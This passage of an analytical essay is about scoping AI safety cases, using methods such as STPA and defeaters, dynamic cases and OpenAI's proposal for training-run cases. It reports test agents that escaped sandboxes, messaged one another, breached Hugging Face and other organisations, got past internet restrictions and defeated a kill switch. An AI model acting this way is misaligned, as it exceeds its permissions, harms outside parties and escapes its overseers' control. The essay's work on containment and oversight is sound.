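The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly settles the scope by naming four harms that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other "systemic" risks, which EU law limits to large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The list gives reviewers something definite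 to check. But an ordinary programming error that an AI model makes in one hospital's software would normally fall outside this scope, so a developer could follow the code faithfully and still have little to tell the hospital about such errors.

### Recent advice on where to draw the line

Ziosi and colleagues find little practical guidance on setting boundaries for systems built from several suppliers' parts. There is no standard way to list what such a system depends on, or to say who is responsible where two parts meet. They consider this a challenge to traditional risk management itself and deliberately offer no solution.

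Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should state what is inside the boundary, what is environment and what is out of scope, and record how the system can change while the claim is in force. In the RobotCorp example, the system includes the model together with the company's scaffolding and permissions, its checks on the code, and safety features in the robots. The model as Google supplies it belongs to the environment, even though it is what everyone is worried about, because RobotCorp relies on it and cannot alter it.

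The three-month claim covers updates, but if RobotCorp changes the model version, the scaffolding or the permissions, the agent may only propose code until somebody has tested the new combination. The case counts harm over the robots' whole life, so the three months presumably refer to when the agent writes the code, which could hurt someone years later.

The team first planned to use Gemini throughout RobotCorp, but found that nobody could make a convincing case for it. To close the scope, they narrowed the use to a coding agent for the product developers, then widened the system to include RobotCorp's software development and the robots' working environment. The case now supports a different decision, which is to pay for more safety work and evidence. The decision about using the agent comes later.

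The paper also tells reviewers to ask whether a case makes sense only because somebody narrowed the boundary. The team reported no such problem in their own draft, which seems generous, since they left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside their project. Those two categories account for three-quarters of the permitted risk, so most of the headline figure rests on arguments that the team did not make. They say so openly, and they note that leaving out misuse might be a failure in a real company. The draft was a trial of a method, and nobody was going to use it to justify running a robot.

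Rismani and colleagues tested boundaries on real projects. They used a method from safety engineering called System Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. An analyst first names the losses to avoid, the system's boundary and its hazards, then maps who or what controls each part, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how they might come about. The team applied this to three AI systems:

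| System | What it does | How the lead researcher learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Infection warning, the Netherlands | Alerts doctors to possible sepsis in premature babies | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
| Insulin dosing, Canada | Adjusts doses for people with diabetes automatically | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Image generation | Produces pictures that artists use to plan videos | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

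The researchers found the usual first step too narrow, because analysts tend to look for deaths, injuries and damage around technical parts that somebody can control. The losses in these cases also included babies' medical privacy, diabetic patients' comfort and independence, and artists' creativity. The developers had limited insight into what their models had learned, so there was little inside the model alone that anyone could act on. The researchers therefore drew boundaries around activities such as collecting data, building the model and using it. They turned these changes into a guideline called PHASE.

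Widening the boundary did not always help, though. For the image generator, "use of the demo" was too vague for anyone to say which hazards a person could control. The researchers replaced it with making and publishing a particular picture, where an artist chooses the prompt and decides whether to publish. The infection warning shows why the scope should include the setting. The same program advises doctors if they may ignore its alarm, but partly controls what they do if the hospital requires them to act on it.

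The study also found hazards that arise when retraining, updates or wider use of a system outpace revisions to its safeguards. One limit of the evidence is that the lead researcher both carried out the analyses and developed the guideline from them, although experts and co-authors checked the results and a pilot study helped refine the wording. The cases show that analysts can find hazards this way, but not that different analysts would choose the same boundaries or that patients would be safer.

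### A coding agent at three boundaries

Suppose a firm sells appointment software to hospitals and wants its programmers to use a coding agent. A dangerous fault is one that could make patients miss urgent appointments. The firm's safety case could cover only the model, the model with its tools, permissions and the firm's staff, or all of these plus suppliers, customers and the public.

| Boundary | What the firm could claim | Evidence it would need | What drops out of sight |
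|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | This version rarely writes dangerous faults in tasks of this kind | Tests on tasks like the firm's own | Tools, permissions, reviewers and what happens to the code |
| The model with its tools, permissions and staff | For three months, this arrangement will release fewer than a stated number of dangerous faults | Records of permissions, trials with planted faults, and figures on reviewers' workload | How hospitals use the software, and what patients go through |
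| All of these with suppliers, customers and the public | Patients will miss no more urgent appointments than before, if the supplier and hospitals keep to stated conditions | Notice of model updates, hospital records and patients' own accounts | Single faults inside large totals, and other firms that use the same model |

If the firm considers the model alone, it might set 3,000 programming tasks and find no dangerous faults. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 1,000. The firm then learns that the agent will make 5,000 changes a month, so the tests are consistent with up to five dangerous faults a month. The tests also don't show whether any of these faults would reach a hospital, since a model without tools can only produce text.

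When the boundary includes the staff, the firm can ask how many faults its reviewers catch. If the agent writes five dangerous faults a month and reviewers catch 95 per cent, then 0.25 a month get through, or one every four months. If managers are pleased with the agent and let it make 15,000 changes a month, it writes 15 dangerous faults, and the hurried reviewers catch only 80 per cent, so three get through every month. The risk has grown twelvefold although the model has not changed. A safety case about the model alone would still be true, but it would not have helped the managers decide whether to let the agent make more changes.

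This boundary still leaves out the hospitals. Suppose the agent makes programming so cheap that the firm builds a booking app, and the hospitals close their telephone lines. Patients without smartphones start to miss urgent appointments, even though the app has no faults. The firm can discover this only if its inquiry includes patients, much as the health board discovered the bus journey only by looking beyond the hospital.

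The widest boundary has a weakness too, because it can hide small faults. If patients at these hospitals miss about 2,000 urgent appointments a month for all reasons, the total will typically vary by about 45 from month to month by chance. Three faults that each cause ten missed appointments would add 30, too few to notice in the total. To find them, the firm would have to go back to its own records of code changes or hear from a hospital that had traced a particular failure.

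The firm also can't promise what others will do. Its supplier may alter the model overnight, and a hospital may ignore a warning to install a correction. So the firm's claim about patients has to be conditional, and somebody has to write the conditions down. Under the European railway standard EN 50129, a supplier of signalling equipment states "safety application conditions", which the railway has to meet for the supplier's claim to hold. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to state such conditions for their models. Developers don't currently give their customers safety cases of this kind, so the firm would have to work out for itself what it was relying on.

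The firm should probably make its main claim about the model together with its tools, permissions and staff. It controls these things, so it can collect the evidence and answer for the result. Tests of the model alone can be part of that evidence, and what the firm expects of its supplier and the hospitals should be listed as assumptions. But this boundary depends on what the firm controls, and it leaves out the patients who would be harmed. They have no part in the argument unless someone at the firm or a hospital has a duty to involve them.

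## How can a safety case close its scope and still answer for what it leaves out?

The hospital software firm can leave hospitals and patients out of its safety case, but its software can still harm them. In 2026 two AI companies disclosed that tests of their models had reached real organisations, because the testers had wrongly assumed that the tests were contained.

### Tests that reached real organisations

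Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the breach reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its service. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's account, published in August, its staff found on 20 July that OpenAI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of the agents' hacking skills. People outside the test therefore knew about the attack at least four days before the people running the test knew that they were probably responsible.

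The testers had relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to keep the agents away from other people's systems, and had assumed that the agents could not work together. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the testers had misconfigured the tests, so the assumption of isolation was false here too. The disclosure came about three months after the earliest of these tests.

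These incidents mostly suggest that companies should test more thoroughly what their inquiry already includes, though someone who agrees with Churchman might take them as proof that companies should sweep in more. The testers' whole plan depended on the sandbox, so it was already part of their inquiry. They could have learned whether it would hold by trying harder to break out of it, without bringing in another science. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company now doing this with teams of its strongest models, which try to escape its sandboxes and reach the internet.

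A single unchecked assumption can add more risk than everything else in a safety case. Suppose the hospital software firm tests its coding agent on a copy of its software that is supposed to have no connection to any hospital. The firm estimates that if the copy is disconnected, the trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming a patient. But there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody left the copy connected, in which case the trial would harm a patient one time in five. The total risk is (0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.2), or about 21 in 10,000. The firm could study the model for a year and reduce that risk by only 1 in 10,000. If an engineer spends a day checking the connection and cuts the chance of a mistake to 1 in 1,000, the total falls to about 3 in 10,000.

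A wider inquiry would still have helped the testers decide how hard to check. Rudner's point that people need more evidence when a mistake would be worse applies to assumptions as well as conclusions. A tester who thinks only about the test may see a leaky sandbox as a nuisance that spoils the results. If he has also thought about the companies a leak could affect, he has a reason to spend another week looking for leaks.

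The inquiry was also too narrow in the work it covered. In August OpenAI explained that its monitoring had concentrated on models its own staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work. The July attack came from a test, which fell into neither category. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is fairly good evidence that monitoring more of the work would have helped. However, OpenAI ran the replay itself, on a system it had expanded after learning what could go wrong, and an alert doesn't stop an attack unless somebody acts on it.

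In another case that summer, the only remedy was to widen the inquiry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests didn't cover, so running those tests more carefully would not have found the failures. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

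Companies therefore need to check their existing assumptions as well as look for what they have missed. Hugging Face was outside the scope of the July test only because the testers expected the sandbox to hold. When only an assumption keeps a party out of a safety case, the company should test that assumption as strictly as it would if the party were included.

### Closing the scope for one decision

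In provisional closure, a company fixes the scope of its safety case for one decision, so that a reviewer has a definite scope to judge, but leaves it open to later revision. The company lists what it has left out, with a reason and an owner for each exclusion. It also sets a date when the case expires and names the events that will reopen it sooner.

The decision has to be specific enough for the firm to put an end date on it, as in "May our programmers use this version, with these permissions, until the end of March?" Nobody can say when the answer to a general question like "Is the coding agent safe?" will go out of date.

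The reason for an exclusion should show whether anyone looked into the matter before leaving it out. This is part of what people owe when they stop inquiring. The exclusion's owner should be someone who can act on the matter and has agreed to do so. An exclusion has no owner if the firm names a hospital manager who has never heard of the coding agent.

Risk managers already keep a similar record, called a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues say it should document the scope and assumptions under which people identified the risks, the methods they used, and how the register has changed over time. The history is useful because a firm might drop an exclusion from its list in February without addressing the matter in its safety case, and a reviewer should be able to see that it was listed in January.

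The firm needs an expiry date as well as reopening events, because an event reopens the case only if somebody notices it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that some change undermines the case without anyone noticing. The chance that this has happened is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, after three months and about 46 per cent after a year. The firm can only guess the monthly figure, but unless it is tiny, an approval with no end date will become unreliable even if nobody makes a mistake.

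Permission should lapse on the expiry date unless somebody renews it. If it continues until somebody objects, a busy firm will probably let the date pass.

### Defeaters and dynamic safety cases

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, lets people record their doubts in a case as "defeaters". A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind "rebutting" and the second "undercutting". Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 for the fictional company RobotCorp.

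Suppose the hospital software firm claims that its reviewers catch 95 per cent of dangerous faults, because they caught that share of the faults that managers planted in a trial. If hospitals then find several dangerous faults that the reviewers missed, those faults are a rebutting defeater. If the reviewers knew which week the trial was on, they may have read more carefully than usual. That possibility is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the evidence even if the claim is true. The firm can answer it by planting faults without warning. If it can't do that, it can claim less, or leave the doubt on record and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

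Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means roughly that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Churchman would have doubted that anyone could reach this for a whole system. Such confidence is easier to defend for one decision with an expiry date, because the firm only has to find the doubts that could matter before that date.

Barrett and colleagues also ask people to look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but true enough for the decision. The claim "Nothing can leave the sandbox" may have been one while models were bad at escaping, but it can become dangerous as models improve, even if the sandbox stays the same.

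They also worry that companies under pressure, sometimes using AI to write the documents, may produce safety cases that nobody properly understands. So they want the decision-maker to state what she does not understand and whether it matters. They treat any unease she feels as a clue that the case may be missing a defeater. They devised tests of whether she can explain the argument, challenge it, and predict what would follow from a change, but nobody has taken them yet.

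Engineers have also worked on keeping a case up to date. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which people would revise throughout a system's life, using an example from aviation. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024. In their version, developers link the claims in a case to measurements, and when a measurement goes outside its limits, software helps them find the claims to revise.

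The firm could link its claim about reviewers to the number of changes each one handles in a day. If managers tripled the agent's workload, the number would pass its limit within days, and somebody would have to recheck the claim. But the software can only respond to what somebody has chosen to measure. If the firm doesn't count patients without smartphones, they could all miss their appointments without setting off an alarm.

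### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to prepare safety documents much earlier, before they continue training a leading model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it has not reached, and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal partly answers the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that work on AI safety cases concentrates on release. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, so a case written only for release would not have covered it.

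The details come close to provisional closure. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, a second member of staff must write a dissent, looking for holes in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team must reply, and then senior leaders review the case. Any of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if somebody later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness. It should also notify outsiders affected by a serious incident as soon as possible. Hugging Face would then have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it, but a company in that position would still have no say before the run begins.

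As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the proposal covers reinforcement learning but not what happens when a company's staff or the public use the model. The proposal states this large exclusion openly. By November OpenAI also had a process for internal and public use, and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

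OpenAI had made the proposal during a pause in training. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that an OpenAI agent had got past the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot, after which OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October. The Insider's November report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, says that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. A team that needs a new case for every task will be tempted to copy the last one.

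### Four exclusions for the coding agent

The hospital software firm has settled on a case that covers the model, its tools and permissions, and the firm's own staff for three months. Its list of exclusions might include these:

| What the case leaves out | Reason | Owner | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hospitals change their services because of the software | The firm doesn't run the hospitals | A patient safety manager at each hospital, who has agreed in writing | A hospital plans to close its telephone line, or patients report that they can't book |
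| Changes the supplier makes to the model | The firm can't control them | The firm's head of engineering | The supplier announces a new version, or the agent's results on a weekly set of test tasks change |
| Deliberate attacks that use the agent | A separate security case covers them | The firm's head of security | The agent tries to use access that nobody gave it, even if the attempt fails |
| Faults that many firms share because they use the same model | The firm can't see other firms' records | Nobody yet (the firm has asked the health regulator) | Another firm or the regulator reports a dangerous fault from the same model |

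The firm reopens the case when a hospital plans to close its telephone line. If the firm waited for missed appointments to rise, patients would already have come to harm, and those without smartphones might have trouble telling anyone. Two events reopen the case for the second exclusion, because the supplier might change the model without announcing it.

The event in the third row follows a suggestion from thezvi, who wants developers to treat an attempt at forbidden behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A firm learns from a blocked attempt that the safeguard worked once, and also that the firm's assumptions about the agent's behaviour may be wrong. It would be foolish to wait for an attempt that succeeds before responding.

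The fourth exclusion has no owner, and the firm should say so. A reviewer may still approve the case, since any firm using the model would have the same gap, but she will know that nobody is watching for this kind of fault.

Reopening a safety case doesn't undo what people have already done. Barrett and colleagues had to deal with three timing problems in the RobotCorp case: the delay between noticing a problem and responding to it, improvements in the model's abilities during the period of the claim, and code already shipped to customers. If the firm reopens its case in the tenth week, the agent will have made more than 11,000 changes, and hospitals will be running many of them. The firm therefore needs a record of which changes the agent made and a way to withdraw them, because otherwise it can only prevent new faults.

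### A reviewer who rejects the purpose

Churchman did not write about safety cases for AI agents, but his account of the four enemies, who do not judge a plan by the good of the whole system, suggests a weakness in such cases. OpenAI's dissenter looks for flaws in the argument that a training run is safe. A safety case takes the proposed use as given and argues that it is safe enough, so if she finds no flaws but still thinks the company should not train the model, the case has no place for her objection.

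Some critics of OpenAI object in this way. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan thinks training should go ahead only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and if that guarantee is hard to give, he considers that the company's problem. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its safeguards.

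thezvi's answer to Heelan is that some expected damage is acceptable if it stays well within what OpenAI can pay and OpenAI does pay, though not if it could be catastrophic. Compensation would be fair to the victims. But the answer turns a prohibition into a price, as the planner in the drug trial did. The managers of a company in Hugging Face's position might accept the money and still object that nobody had asked them whether they would take the risk.

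The hospital software firm could ask a nurse to review its safety case. Suppose she thinks that frightened patients should be able to telephone a person. She believes the agent writes good code, and that worries her, because cheap and reliable software lets hospitals close their telephone lines. Evidence of fewer faults would only strengthen her objection.

The firm should let the critic set out her objection in her own words, and somebody with the power to cancel the project should reply in writing, without first turning the objection into a score. Someone outside the firm, perhaps a patients' group, should choose the critic, because managers would tend to pick one they get on with.

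It is harder to say how much power the nurse should have. OpenAI's senior reviewers each have a veto, but they all work for a company that exists to build such models. If every outsider who rejected a purpose had a veto, almost nothing would go ahead, and the enemies can be wrong. If the nurse has no power, the firm can hear her out and change nothing. A reasonable compromise is to let her refer the question to people with the authority to answer it. The firm should not be deciding whether hospitals keep their telephone lines, so she could require the hospitals' boards to debate that in public before the booking app goes live.

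### Rituals and convenient omissions

People can fill in a list of exclusions without thinking. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees, adds that people determined to game a rule will always manage it, and worries about how OpenAI's proposal relies on enumerating risks. Robinson also complained, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, that OpenAI fixes safety problems only when they emerge. Provisional closure would have the same fault if the scope were reopened only after someone was injured.

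The best remedy is to test the list with drills. An auditor could pick an exclusion at random, call its owner and ask what she would do if the reopening event happened that night, or stage the event and time the response. Robinson cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, and a realistic drill might expose such a fault beforehand. A drill can't make managers care about safety, but it is much harder to pass one by copying last year's form.

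A developer may also leave out whatever would make its case fail. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may try to get their systems into a category with lighter rules, and a company that writes its own scope has an even easier way to avoid awkward questions. To counter this, every exclusion should also limit what the company may claim. If it leaves out what happens in hospitals, it can say that it releases few dangerous faults, but it can't advertise that its software is safe for patients. This discourages convenient omissions, at least when customers and regulators read the claim closely.

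Outsiders should also be able to add to the list. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such a list should be more trustworthy than one the developer writes itself. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

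### Endless reopening and the need for public rules

If a case is easy to reopen, it may never stay closed long enough to be useful. Opponents might want this, but automatic monitoring could also cause it by accident. Suppose the coding agent makes 5,000 changes a month and a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, giving the firm five false alarms. The agent would hardly ever run if each alarm reopened the whole case for two weeks, but the firm would lose only two and a half hours a month if each one stopped the agent for half an hour while somebody checked.

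The firm can therefore use sensitive alarms if most of them lead to only a short pause. Under an OpenAI rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert turns out to be real, people can use the links in a dynamic safety case to see which claims depend on whatever failed, and reopen only those. Opponents, like the water company's residents, should have to bring new evidence or point to an overlooked group. Some disputes will still drag on, but that is better than a case that nobody can reopen after it has gone wrong.

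However, no list gives the firm authority over anyone else. The firm can note that other users of the model may face the same faults, but it would take a regulator to require fault reports from all of them, combine the reports and order the users to stop using that version. A longer safety case can't do any of this, and a company might even use one to argue that no law is necessary.

OpenAI accepts that voluntary measures are not enough. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules in the United States in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed requiring every company to prove it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how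 anyone would enforce this and what governments would do. Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures for this. If only the company can tell when a model has passed the agreed level, the company decides when it has to produce new proof.

So the objection is right that some harms need public rules, and at best the list helps people see which rules are missing. If a hundred firms write "nobody yet" beside the same exclusion, a regulator who reads their cases will know where to start, but she can act only if lawmakers have given her the power.
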